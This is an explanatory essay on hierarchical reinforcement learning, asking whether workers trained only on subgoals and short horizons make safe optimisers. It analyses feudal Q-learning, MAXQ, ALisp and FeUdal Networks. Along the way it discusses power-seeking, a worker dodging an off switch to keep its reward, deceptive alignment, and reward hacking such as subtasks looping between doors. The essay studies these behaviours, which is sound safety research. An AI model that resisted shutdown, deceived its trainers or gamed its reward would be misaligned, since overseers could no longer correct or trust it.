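# Reward hiding and short-sighted workers as a way to bound low-level agents

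## Managers, workers and the claim that narrow workers are safer

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that split control of a system between levels working at different speeds. In the two-level case, a slow policy, the manager, sets subgoals, and a fast policy, the worker, acts to reach them. Researchers adopted this split mainly because it helps systems learn. Largely separately, writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued that components with bounded tasks or short horizons are safer than a single system that optimises an open-ended objective. Combining these ideas leads to the claim that a worker ought to be a safe optimiser, however capable it is, if training rewards it only for its current subgoal and only over the next few steps.

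### Reinforcement learning with one level and with two

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard set-up as a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function scores each action with a number. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards if it follows its policy, and training looks for a policy that maximizes this total.

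Take a legged robot that has to carry a parcel from the third floor of a building to a desk on the first. Its state is its joint angles and camera images, its actions are forces at the joints, and it gets a reward of 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 at every other step. Most methods count late rewards for less than early ones. The discounted return from step t is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

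where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value; at γ = 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003%, and at γ = 0 nothing counts except the reward for the present step. The discount factor thus sets a soft limit on the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action. A designer can also set a hard limit by cutting the sum off after a fixed number of steps. Myopic training is training with a very short horizon, in the strict case a single step.

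The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters θ by following gradients. In the simplest version the robot acts for a while, and each action it took then contributes an update:

θ ← θ + α · G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable in that state, and α is a small step size. A larger return moves the parameters further in that direction, and a return of zero leaves them unchanged. (Practical versions subtract a typical return first, so that worse-than-usual results make an action less likely.) The safety argument depends entirely on the designer's wishes entering this update only through the number G_t.

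For the parcel robot the update has a hard job. A trip might take 10,000 joint commands, and a single 1 or 0 at the end carries very little information about which of them helped. With a hierarchy, the manager picks a waypoint every 50 steps or so: the top of the stairs, the landing, the corridor. The worker receives the waypoint and moves the legs. The manager's return adds up the task reward, which is the reward for the overall objective, over the whole trip. The worker's return adds up a goal reward, which measures progress to the waypoint g and stops when the manager sets the next one, K steps later:

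G_t(worker) = Σ γ^k · r_goal(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}, g), for k from 0 to K − 1

If the manager sends the robot to the wrong staircase, the worker still earns full reward for getting it there. Training the worker only on the reward for reaching the manager's goal is called reward hiding, an idea that dates back to a 1993 "feudal" system. In systems built from language models, the manager is usually called an orchestrator and the workers are called subagents.

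The manager-worker split did not begin as a safety measure. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, attributes the faster learning of these systems to three things. Exploration improves, because the system can try out whole behaviours and aim at subgoals nearer than the final one. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions produced a result, also improves, because each stretch of 50 steps is evaluated separately. And skills transfer, since a controller that can climb one staircase is useful in other tasks. Of the benefits the survey discusses, interpretability is the closest to safety. A person can follow and correct a robot's plan if it reads "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", but not if it is a list of joint forces.

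The same survey describes a drawback of narrow workers. A ready-made skill for opening doors saves the robot from learning the movements again, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle and that a more flexible low-level policy would have opened. Designers therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to loosen the worker's bounds.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for narrow workers has four premises and a conclusion.

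1. Training reinforces only behaviour that raises the signal it uses.
2. The worker's signal covers only the subgoal, because reward hiding keeps the task reward out of it.
3. The signal covers only a few steps.
4. Gaining resources, resisting correction and preparing later gains mostly pay off outside the subgoal or after those few steps.
5. So training gives the worker no reason to do any of them.

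The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. Formal work on power-seeking supports it. Turner, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proved sufficient conditions under which optimal policies tend to keep their options open. Shutdown leaves no options open because it is a state that leads only back to itself, so policies that maximise average reward over the long run tend to avoid it. Turner also speculated that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek large amounts of resources. A model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes the dependence on the horizon explicit. A misaligned agent in the model must choose between confronting humans and accepting the risk of shutdown, and confrontation is the better choice for it if and only if γ exceeds a threshold γ*.

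That is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to build short-sighted workers, but the proposition shows only that a threshold exists in one simplified model. It doesn't establish how short a real system's horizon would need to be. The danger from far-sighted agents is also disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that Turner's argument needs a further step to get from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity.

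The premise also has an exception, which is why it needs the word "mostly". Suppose somebody reaches for the robot's off switch at step 10 of a 50-step walk to the landing. A robot that dodges still collects its goal reward at step 50, and training would reinforce the dodge. A short horizon reduces the number of occasions on which resisting correction increases reward, but does not eliminate them.

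The conclusion also covers only what training encourages, and leaves open what the trained worker will do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training with a one-step horizon, presents a method that removes the incentive reinforcement learning creates for multi-step schemes, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy contains none. Researchers mark this gap by distinguishing myopic training from myopic reasoning, which is a property of the trained policy.

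### Who has argued for bounded components

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the most extensive case for bounded components. It proposes that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each performing a task for a client, with no single agent pursuing its own goals in the world. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

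Drexler disputes a common reading of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. The thesis is that a wide range of final goals make the same subgoals useful: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Drexler accepts this but stresses that it applies only to agents whose goals concern the future. A translation system's only goal is to translate the current sentence. Seizing resources would not help it do that and would waste effort, however intelligent the system became.

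A narrow goal is not enough by itself, though. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow aim, but could lead to the enormous subgoal of converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Limits on time and resources rule this out for a service. In the hierarchy, premise 2 therefore provides little safety without premise 3, because a worker with a tiny subgoal and unlimited time to perfect it would have the same reason to acquire resources as Minsky's chess player.

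Drexler also makes a stronger claim than the numbered argument does. He argues that when an objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalises resource use and side effects, stronger optimisation removes off-task abilities, much as optimising a car for racing leaves no room for a load of passengers. On this view, training would discourage power-seeking, whereas the numbered argument concludes only that training doesn't encourage it. Drexler's claim requires the objective to include the penalty on resource use. The parcel robot's goal reward measures only progress to a waypoint, so it supports only the weaker conclusion.

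Two further points limit how far Drexler's case applies to managers and workers. First, people bound a service by defining a task and paying for its completion, whereas a learned manager chooses subgoals by whatever pattern raised the task reward, and nothing in its training keeps those subgoals modest. Second, Drexler expects that the organisations or AI agents that employ services may actively pursue the instrumental goals that the services lack. In a hierarchy the manager is the employer, so bounding the worker leaves the manager's open-ended objective in place.

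Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger focus on time instead. Their *Open Problems with Myopia* treats agents that give no weight to later time steps as a possible route to safe general AI. Their main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training in order to get its way afterwards. Such deception gives up reward now for reward later, so an agent that never makes that trade should not deceive. They present this as a hope with several known problems, and add that short-sightedness can only help with what an agent is trying to do, so a short-sighted agent that misjudges its instructions can still do damage.

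*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds the limit into the agent's planning procedure. The agent acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, in a model of the world that ends there. Holtman lists three benefits. The agent never invests in new capabilities that take more than N steps to pay off, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future have no immediate safety implications. In an all-out fight, its human opponents could exploit its short planning horizon. This bound is firmer than the one in premise 3, where the designer shortens the training signal and so controls only what training rewards, not how far ahead the agent plans.

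The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives reasons both for and against thinking that short-sighted components would be useful enough. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith observes that a myopic agent is more likely to give up a given kind of power once it is done with it, and that myopic systems can perform sub-tasks, but that there will plausibly be demand for non-myopic systems too. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith writes that finding bugs in a codebase, running short experiments and testing security do not seem to need especially long-term goals, but that some valuable tasks may require applying superhuman optimisation directly to an ambitious, long-range objective. A hierarchy is one way to handle such tasks, since the manager can take the long view while the workers stay short-sighted, but it requires a far-sighted manager.

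### Reward, knowledge and horizon come apart

People who call a worker narrow may mean that training does not reward it for the task, that it does not know the task, or that it gives no weight to the distant future. A worker can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Suppose an orchestrator gives a subagent the full plan for a product launch and asks it to keep one test server running for the month beforehand. Training rewards the subagent only for uptime, not for the success of the launch, and counts day 30 as heavily as day 1. The subagent can still see the whole plan, and it has an incentive to look a month ahead, for instance by hoarding spare computing capacity in case the server has problems later.

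In another version of the robot example, the leg controller receives only joint angles and a waypoint, so its inputs contain no information about parcels. But training credits every step of the trip with the undiscounted reward for delivery. Drexler notes that trained agents act without receiving rewards, so the finished controller cannot learn about parcels from rewards either. Although the controller is ignorant of the task, training has shaped all its habits to serve that task over the whole trip.

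The remaining case is the method of Farquhar and colleagues. In one of their experiments, a language model reads a programming problem, writes tests for it, and then writes code to pass the tests. Training picks the policy that maximises r_I + r_A at each step separately, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the job. So the model knows the task and is rewarded for serving it, but training optimises only one step at a time.

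The numbered argument relies on reward and horizon and does not require workers to be ignorant. Drexler defends this omission by arguing that a translator with broad knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives still performs a bounded task, and performs it better. Information hiding, the practice of keeping each level ignorant of the goals and details that belong to the others, limits what a worker could do even if its incentives turned out to be bad, but does not help an overseer learn what those incentives are. It works because information missing from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs. Drexler's example is that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from language-free knowledge of physics.

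### Leaks

Real systems depart from the design described in premises 2 and 3. A leak is any route by which the task reward or a long horizon shapes the worker's behaviour. Where manager and worker form one connected network, gradients of the task reward can pass back through the subgoal and change the worker's parameters. Designers may add a share of the task reward to the worker's own reward so that the levels cooperate. A subtask may last so long that a horizon ending with it is no longer short. Bootstrapping, which uses estimated future value in place of rewards not yet observed, can make the worker's training signal depend on what happens after the deadline. Developers who keep the workers that gave the best overall results select on the task reward, even if no gradient carries it to the worker. A worker may also reason far ahead even though its training on subgoals never rewarded it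 for doing so.

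## Hiding the task reward from the worker

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) introduced reward hiding with a system whose lower levels receive reward only for obeying the level above. Its maze experiment suggests that workers can become competent this way. But a worker that receives no reward for what happens after its subtask may finish the subtask in a way that makes the rest of the job harder, a drawback that later researchers worked out exactly.

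### Feudal Q-learning in a maze

The system uses Q-learning, which in its simplest form needs no neural network. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, the agent moves the entry part of the way towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted best entry for the new state s′:

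Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Ordinary ("flat") Q-learning keeps one table for the whole maze, whereas Dayan and Hinton give each manager in a hierarchy its own table. Their table entries stand for path lengths, so the smallest entry is best.

The hierarchy comes from dividing the map. An 8×8 maze splits into four quarters, each quarter into four blocks, and each block into four squares. The whole maze, each quarter and each block has its own manager. Only the block managers move the agent, so they are the workers at the bottom. Each quarter's manager takes orders from the maze's manager and gives orders to the managers of its blocks.

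The five commands are the four compass directions and *, an order to search for the goal inside the current area. The manager of the whole maze always works under *, since there is nowhere outside the maze to go, but it can give any of the five commands to the quarter below it. A block's manager can choose only among the four directions, because the agent cannot search in steps smaller than its moves.

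Suppose the agent is in a northern quarter and the top manager orders it south. The quarter's manager looks up its entries for the agent's current block and the command "south", and picks a direction in which to leave the block, which might be west if a wall blocks the direct way. The block's manager then looks up its entries for the agent's current square and the command "west", and picks a single step. The command is therefore part of each lower level's state, so the same square can lead to different moves under different commands. The lower levels learn what "south" means only from the reward for obeying it.

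After the step, a level updates its table only if the agent has changed position at that level's scale and every level below did as ordered. If the quarter's manager ordered west but the agent moved into the block to the south, the manager learns nothing from the crossing. Dayan and Hinton want managers to learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". Without this rule, a manager would credit its order with a result that came from disobedience. Learning therefore starts at the bottom, because the higher levels have little to learn from until the lower ones obey. Later the top levels learn quickly, since they have far fewer states.

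### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under reward hiding, managers must reward workers for doing as ordered, whether or not the result satisfies the manager's own order from above. A worker gets its reward for reaching its subgoal even if the manager was wrong to set it, and gets nothing for missing the subgoal even if its actions happen to achieve what the manager was trying to do. Dayan and Hinton point out that this lets the lower levels become good at moving around before the agent has ever reached the goal.

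Information is hidden in both directions. A worker does not know what task its manager was given, and the manager's superior does not know what choices the manager made to carry out that task. Each level needs information about the maze only at the scale of its own decisions. Managers do need to know what counts as success in the tasks they set, and they need some measure of the effort spent achieving it.

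Reward hiding keeps the task out of the worker's signal only to the extent that the manager's commands differ from the task. A worker ordered "south" has a subgoal that does not depend on where the goal is, but a worker ordered to search its block succeeds only by finding the goal, so its own reward coincides with the task reward.

### What the maze experiment found

Dayan and Hinton compared their system with flat Q-learning on a 32×32 maze, measuring how many steps the agent needed to reach the goal, averaged over all possible testing locations. The feudal system was slower at first because many of its early moves didn't carry out any order, so the higher levels learned nothing from them. It also had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong areas. After a while it learned much faster than flat Q-learning, because a manager that expected the goal to be in another part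 of the maze could send the agent straight there.

The pattern was similar after the goal was moved. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned how to get around. Tests on mazes of different sizes suggested that this advantage appears after fewer iterations on more complex tasks.

The speed comparison is weak evidence because Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the learning parameters, and they warn that the results need careful interpretation as a result. The claim that workers can become competent under reward hiding doesn't depend on which system was faster, because the lower levels learned to carry out large moves efficiently, including moves the current task never used.

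Sharing the task reward with the worker has also worked. Dayan and Hinton describe an independent 1992 study by J. W. Jameson, who built two-level systems to balance a pole. In one version, the lower level earned its reward by following the upper level's commands. In another, both levels received the same reward from the world. Both versions learned to balance the pole for long periods.

Dayan and Hinton also concede several inefficiencies. Every worker has to learn to carry out every order its manager might give, including useless ones, so the method is better suited to environments where the tasks change. A worker with access to the order its manager had received could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager. But if every worker had all this information, each would face a state space as large as that of the whole problem, and the hierarchy would have no point.

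Dayan and Hinton consider another problem more serious. What happens next in the maze can depend on details that a manager's coarse view leaves out. For example, if a barrier runs through a quarter of the maze, the agent is in the same quarter on either side, but its way out is different. They say such missing details can make the manager's problem insoluble.

### The price of ignoring what comes next

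Dietterich (2000) observes in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that feudal Q-learning does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. Dietterich's method, MAXQ, does converge to one, so we can say exactly what a narrow worker gives up.

In MAXQ, a programmer divides the task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it can use, and a pseudo-reward that rates its possible end states. MAXQ hides less of the task reward than the feudal system does, because a MAXQ worker receives any reward the environment gives while its subtask is running, plus the pseudo-reward at the end. It receives nothing for what happens after the subtask ends.

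The method splits the value of taking action a during subtask i into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the reward expected while action a runs, and C, the completion function, is the reward expected from when a finishes until subtask i ends. An action can itself be a smaller subtask, so the same split repeats at each level.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5×5 grid that loses 1 point for every action and earns 20 for delivering a passenger. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the destination is seven moves further on. The taxi loses 1 point for the first move, which completes the navigation subtask, so the completion function C for navigation is 0. It loses another point for picking up the passenger. Driving to the destination and letting the passenger out takes 8 actions and earns 20 points, for a net 12. The total is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10. The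 20 points for delivery appear only in the top level's completion function, and the navigation worker deals only with the −1 and the 0.

Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the resulting behaviour. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. MAXQ converges to a recursively optimal policy, which can be much worse than a hierarchically optimal one.

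Suppose a robot must leave a room and reach a target outside, and each step gives a reward of -1. The near exit is 3 steps away, and the target is another 20 steps from there. The far exit is 6 steps away, and the target is only 5 steps beyond it. A worker told only to leave the room will take the near exit, so the whole trip takes 23 steps, although the hierarchy allows a trip of 11. The result is not hierarchically optimal, but it is recursively optimal, because the worker's policy is the best one for leaving the room and the manager's policy is the best one given that worker.

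The size of this loss varies a lot across published experiments. In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008) built a small two-room world where the loss is very large. Each move subtracts 1 point and burns a unit of fuel, and moving with an empty tank subtracts 10 more points. The only place to refuel is in the left room, and the goal, worth 10 points, is in the right room. A worker whose job is to leave the left room has enough fuel to do so and takes the lower door without filling up. The run then scores −50. The hierarchically optimal policy fills the tank, leaves by the upper door and scores 3.

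In a larger taxi world with a fuel limit, Schultink and colleagues found very little difference between the two kinds of policy. The loss disappears when a subtask can end in only one state. Dietterich suggests that earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because they mostly studied subtasks of that kind.

Dietterich argues that the loss is often worth accepting. A worker that ignores what follows its subtask can use the same skill wherever the target is, and can leave the target's location out of its state. In one of Dietterich's navigation experiments, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning when it could ignore irrelevant details, but much more slowly than flat Q-learning when it could not. Klissarov and colleagues describe the same trade-off as typical of hierarchical agents, which give up some performance to learn from less experience. Designers therefore have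 a practical reason to keep workers narrow, apart from safety.

### Telling the worker what each exit is worth

The direct way to recover the 12 lost steps is to include what happens after the subtask in the worker's value estimates. David Andre and Stuart Russell did this in 2002 for ALisp, a language in which a programmer writes part of an agent's program and leaves the remaining choices to learning. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, describe the result as a sum of three terms:

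Q(ω, u) = Q_r(ω, u) + Q_c(ω, u) + Q_e(ω, u)

Here ω is the state of the environment together with the agent's place in the program, and u is the choice the agent is considering. Q_r is the reward expected while the agent carries out u. Q_c is the reward expected after that, until the current subroutine ends. MAXQ has counterparts of Q_r and Q_c, but not of Q_e, which is the reward expected after the subroutine ends.

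For the robot's first step in the two-exit room, the numbers are:

| First step towards | Q_r | Q_c | Q_r + Q_c | Q_e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near exit | −1 | −2 | −3 | −20 | −23 |
| Far exit | −1 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −11 |

With the first two terms alone, the near exit looks better. Adding Q_e reverses the order, and the worker takes the 11-step route.

It can do so only because Q_e contains information about the overall task. Suppose the target moves to 5 steps from the near exit and 20 from the far one. Nothing in the room has changed, but the totals become −8 and −26, so the worker should now take the near exit. To choose correctly in both cases, the worker needs to know where the target is or receive numbers calculated from that location.

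Q_e therefore undermines premises 2 and 3, because the worker's choices now depend on the reward for the overall task and on events long after its subtask has ended. In the taxi world of Marthi and colleagues, the Q_e of a subroutine that steers the taxi to one passenger includes the fares from every later passenger.

The fuel example shows why this matters for safety. Filling the tank doesn't help a worker leave the room, so a worker with only that job has no reason to do it without Q_e. With Q_e, the worker gathers fuel for use after its own subtask. This is a harmless case of the resource gathering described in premise 4, and the designer wants it here.

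Marthi and colleagues also give an example that resembles shutdown avoidance. They add cliffs to the taxi world, and driving off one brings a large penalty and ends the run. The taxi must choose between a stingy passenger on the plains and a generous one in the mountains. The best choice depends on how much future reward the taxi would lose by falling. A subroutine that counted only Q_r and Q_c would consider the penalty and the lost fare. If it also counts Q_e, then the more reward lies beyond its own task, the more reason it has to avoid ending the run. This is again useful behaviour in a taxi, but the same term would give a worker a reason to avoid being switched off.

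Q_e is also hard to learn, because it can depend on almost anything in the environment. Marthi and colleagues make this easier by having the parent subroutine pass its child a value for each state in which the child might finish. The child learns how likely its choices are to lead to each of those states, and calculates Q_e from these probabilities and the parent's values. It can ignore any variable that it does not affect or that makes no difference to the parent's values. The information passed down is much more compact, but it still includes the parent's estimate of the value of everything that follows.

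Schultink and colleagues send the same information through the reward. Their manager adds a subsidy to the worker's reward, equal to the manager's value for the state in which the worker finishes minus its value for the worst state in which the worker could finish. In the two-exit room, the manager values the near exit at −20 and the far exit at −5, so the subsidy is 0 for the near exit and 15 for the far one. The worker's total is −3 for the near exit and −6 + 15 = 9 for the far one, so it takes the far exit. It doesn't need to know about the target, because the subsidy already reflects it.

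Schultink and colleagues have no proof that their method always finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but it did so in the two-room fuel world. They note that it would have failed if the worker's state had left out the fuel level. A subsidy for leaving with a full tank cannot guide a worker that can't tell whether the tank is full. Hiding information can therefore still limit a worker after the designer stops hiding the reward, but only for variables that the worker can't detect in some other way.

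MAXQ's pseudo-rewards can have the same effect. If the programmer sets them to −20 for the near exit and −5 for the far one, the recursively optimal policy also takes the far exit. But the programmer has to guess these values correctly. Dietterich describes an earlier method by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin that starts with guesses and repeatedly replaces them with values computed from the whole problem. With these updates, the pseudo-rewards are no longer fixed by the programmer, and they give the worker information about the task reward.

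Recent work still involves the same choice. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe a subtask's return as the rewards collected while it runs plus an "exit reward" when it ends. For a worker that pursues a goal, the exit reward can be zero. An option is a sub-policy with rules for when it may start and when it stops, and its exit reward can be the parent's value for the state where it ends. A designer can therefore turn a narrow worker into one that serves the whole task by changing only the exit reward.

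### Ordering a particular exit

The manager can also fix the two-exit problem without giving the worker Q_e. It replaces the order "leave the room" with two possible orders, "leave by the near exit" and "leave by the far exit". The worker learns the shortest way to carry out each. For each exit, the manager adds the steps the worker takes to leave the room to the steps in the rest of the trip. It compares 3 + 20 with 6 + 5 and orders the far exit. The robot reaches the target in 11 steps, and the worker's training signal never includes the 20 or the 5.

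This works because every route that satisfies "leave by the far exit" finishes at the same door, so Q_e would be −5 for all of them. Adding the same number to every choice doesn't change which one is best. Marthi and colleagues use this reasoning to show that a subroutine can ignore Q_e whenever its choices don't affect the state in which it finishes.

They also warn that this condition rarely holds in practice. If the robot uses fuel, two routes to the same door may leave it with different amounts, so the order has to specify the fuel level as well as the door. In the two-room world of Schultink and colleagues, the worker can leave the left room in 12 different states, which matches two doors and six possible fuel levels. To control the outcome fully, a manager would need 12 orders instead of one. If traffic outside also changed from minute to minute, the arrival time would matter too.

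To give specific orders, the manager therefore has to identify which differences between endings matter later, have a command for each, and estimate what the worker will use up in carrying it out. The worker has to learn all of these commands, including those the manager will never use, which is one of the inefficiencies that Dayan and Hinton concede.

The manager, or the programmer who defines its commands, also has to state exactly what counts as success. In Dietterich's example, a robot moves through a maze of hallways and intersections, and one subtask is to leave a hallway by entering an intersection. Unless the definition of success rules out the intersection where the robot started, the worker learns to take one step back into it, since that is the easiest way to finish. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behaviour the designer did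 not want. A method that takes the whole task into account avoids this, because going back to the start does not help the robot reach its final goal.

Dietterich's two-room maze can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room counts either reaching the goal or leaving the room as success. From most squares, a door is closer than the goal. The robot then leaves the left room for the right one, goes back to the left, and repeats this forever. Each worker succeeds every time, and the robot never reaches the goal. Reward hiding makes workers reliable at satisfying the order as written, so mistakes in the order go straight through to behaviour. (Obedience to orders that are harmful raises a separate set of problems.)

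A manager can make up for some imprecision by choosing subtasks more often. Liu and Jing constructed a small grid world with random movement and a penalty of 1 for every step. A manager that waits for each subtask to finish before choosing another needs 12 steps on average. The same manager needs 11 if it can choose again after every step, and a manager trained to choose at every step needs 8. The other policies in the hierarchy stay the same, so these gains require no change to the workers' rewards.

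However, more frequent and more detailed orders bring back the problem the hierarchy was meant to solve, because a manager that dictates every step faces the same long sequence of decisions as a flat learner. To avoid this, designers can accept some loss of performance or give the worker part of the task reward, as many later systems do.

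## Gradients that pass between manager and worker

The feudal maze system stores its values in tables, so the task reward can reach a worker only if someone adds it to the worker's reward or value estimates. Neural networks add another route, because when a manager network feeds its subgoal into a worker network, the two form one function and training can pass gradients from one level to the other. A designer who wants a narrow worker then has to decide which gradients to let through, as well as what to reward.

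### One loss for both levels

Training a network end to end means adjusting all its parameters to reduce one loss, a number that measures how bad the final output is. Suppose the manager turns the state s into a subgoal g = φ·s, and the worker turns the subgoal into an action a = θ·g. The correct action is 6, so the loss is ½(a − 6)². With s = 1, φ = 2 and θ = 1, the action is 2, which is 4 too low. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss is −4 × g = −8 for the worker's parameter and −4 × θ × s = −4 for the manager's. A training step of size 0.1 raises θ to 1.8 and φ to 2.4, which raises the action to 4.32. The error in the action changes the worker and, through the subgoal, the manager.

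This loss doesn't determine what g means. Training is finished once φ × θ = 6, and 2 × 3, 3 × 2 and −1 × −6 are all equally good, so the manager may send 2, 3 or −1 in the same situation and get the same action. In a large network, the subgoal is a long vector in a code that only the two levels use. An overseer can't read it as an order or check whether the worker obeyed it. A goal reward fixes the code's meaning. If the worker earns reward for bringing the robot to position g, then 3 has to mean position 3.

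A stop-gradient cuts the connection for training purposes only. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a clear definition. It divides the layers of a language model into blocks and computes the output of block k as

h_k = F_k(sg[h_{k−1}])

where sg is the stop-gradient operator. Every block receives the same numbers as it would without the operator, but no gradient crosses the boundary, so each block learns only from its own loss. In the small example, a stop-gradient on g leaves the action at 2 and the worker's derivative at −8, but sets the manager's derivative to 0. The manager then needs a loss of its own. A stop-gradient thus blocks learning signals but hides no information, because the worker still sees whatever the manager sends.

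The effect on the safety argument depends on where a gradient comes from and where it goes. If a task gradient reaches the worker's parameters, premise 2 fails, because training adjusts the worker to serve the task regardless of the subgoal it receives. If a gradient of the goal reward reaches the manager, the worker stays narrow, but the manager can increase that reward by setting subgoals the worker already achieves. If the two levels share layers, usually the ones that process images, losses from both levels shape those layers. The worker then acts on features that the task reward helped to select, even if its own layers receive no task gradient.

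### FeUdal Networks

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues turned Dayan and Hinton's idea into a neural network that plays video games. A shared perception module converts the screen into 256 features. The manager maps these features to a latent state s_t, a vector that summarises the situation. Its recurrent network (one with a memory) then outputs a goal vector g_t of length 1.

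The worker has its own recurrent network, which produces a vector of 16 numbers for each available action. The worker adds up the manager's most recent goals, compresses the sum to 16 numbers with a learned linear map, and compares the result with each action's vector, giving better matches a higher probability. The linear map has no constant term, so it can't produce a fixed vector that would let the worker ignore the manager.

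A goal specifies a direction in the latent space rather than a location. Suppose the latent state has only two dimensions and moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5) over ten steps. The change is (3, 4), which points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the manager's goal is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity between the goal and the change is 1, a perfect match. If the goal is (1, 0), the similarity is 0.6.

The manager learns from the task reward through the update

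∇g_t = A_t · ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ))

where c is the manager's horizon of 10 steps and A_t, the advantage, is the return minus the return that the manager expected. If the change (3, 4) led to a better return than expected, the update turns the goal towards (0.6, 0.8). If it led to a worse one, the goal turns away. The manager therefore learns which directions are worth taking without calculating how its goals affected the worker's individual actions. Vezhnevets and colleagues show that this is a correct policy gradient if the worker's movements scatter around the goal direction in a particular bell-shaped pattern. Training the worker to follow its goals makes that assumption more accurate over time.

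The worker's goal reward averages the match over the last ten goals:

r_t(goal) = (1/c) · Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i from 1 to c

No gradient passes from the worker through the goal into the manager. The manager's update also treats the latent states as constants. Otherwise the manager could improve the match by changing how it represents the states instead of choosing better directions.

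Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked the gradient between the levels to preserve the meaning of the goals, not to keep the worker narrow. End-to-end training would have reduced the goals to internal variables. In the full system, the worker receives the task reward directly and is trained to maximise R + α·R(goal), where R is the task reward and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The two levels can also have different discount factors. In most of the Atari experiments, the worker's was 0.95 and the manager's was either 0.95 or 0.99.

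Removing R from the worker's reward would restore reward hiding, but the task would still influence the worker in two ways. First, the manager and worker share a perception module, and Vezhnevets and colleagues describe no stop-gradient there. Second, the goal reward measures movement in a latent space that the manager learns from the task reward. If the game rewards the player for collecting keys, the latent space will probably represent keys, and the worker will earn goal reward for changes that involve them. This influence is weaker than a share of the task reward, because the worker still gets full reward for following a bad goal, but it makes the worker's objective depend on the task.

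### What the ablations found

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared the system with a flat agent built around an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. The two differed most in games where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must avoid lethal traps and collect a key before earning any reward. The hierarchical agent solved the first room within 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. The flat agent needed more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, and stayed there until about 900 million. The hierarchical agent's goals in the first room corresponded to useful waypoints such as the ladder and the key. But the flat agent did better in Alien, and a flat agent with a short horizon did best in Seaquest and Breakout.

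To find out which parts mattered, they changed the system in several ways:

| Variant | How the manager learns | Worker's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Cosine update | Task and goal | Best |
| End to end | Gradients from the worker | Task only | Much worse |
| Ordinary policy gradient | Treats the goal as an action and learns by trial and error | Task and goal | Much worse |
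| Absolute goals | As in the full system, but a goal is a place | Task and goal | Much worse |
| Purely feudal | Cosine update | Goal only | Better than the other three variants, worse than the full system |

The purely feudal version is closest to the narrow worker in the safety argument. It outperformed the end-to-end version, so training a worker only on its goals can produce higher scores than training the whole system on one loss. But the full system outperformed both, which gives designers a reason to reward the worker for the task as well.

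The end-to-end version's poor result is harder to interpret because this version removes the goal reward and opens the gradient path at the same time, and either change could be the cause. The ablations also measure only scores. They don't test whether a worker trained purely on goals behaves differently when, for example, the task would benefit from an action that its goal doesn't call for.

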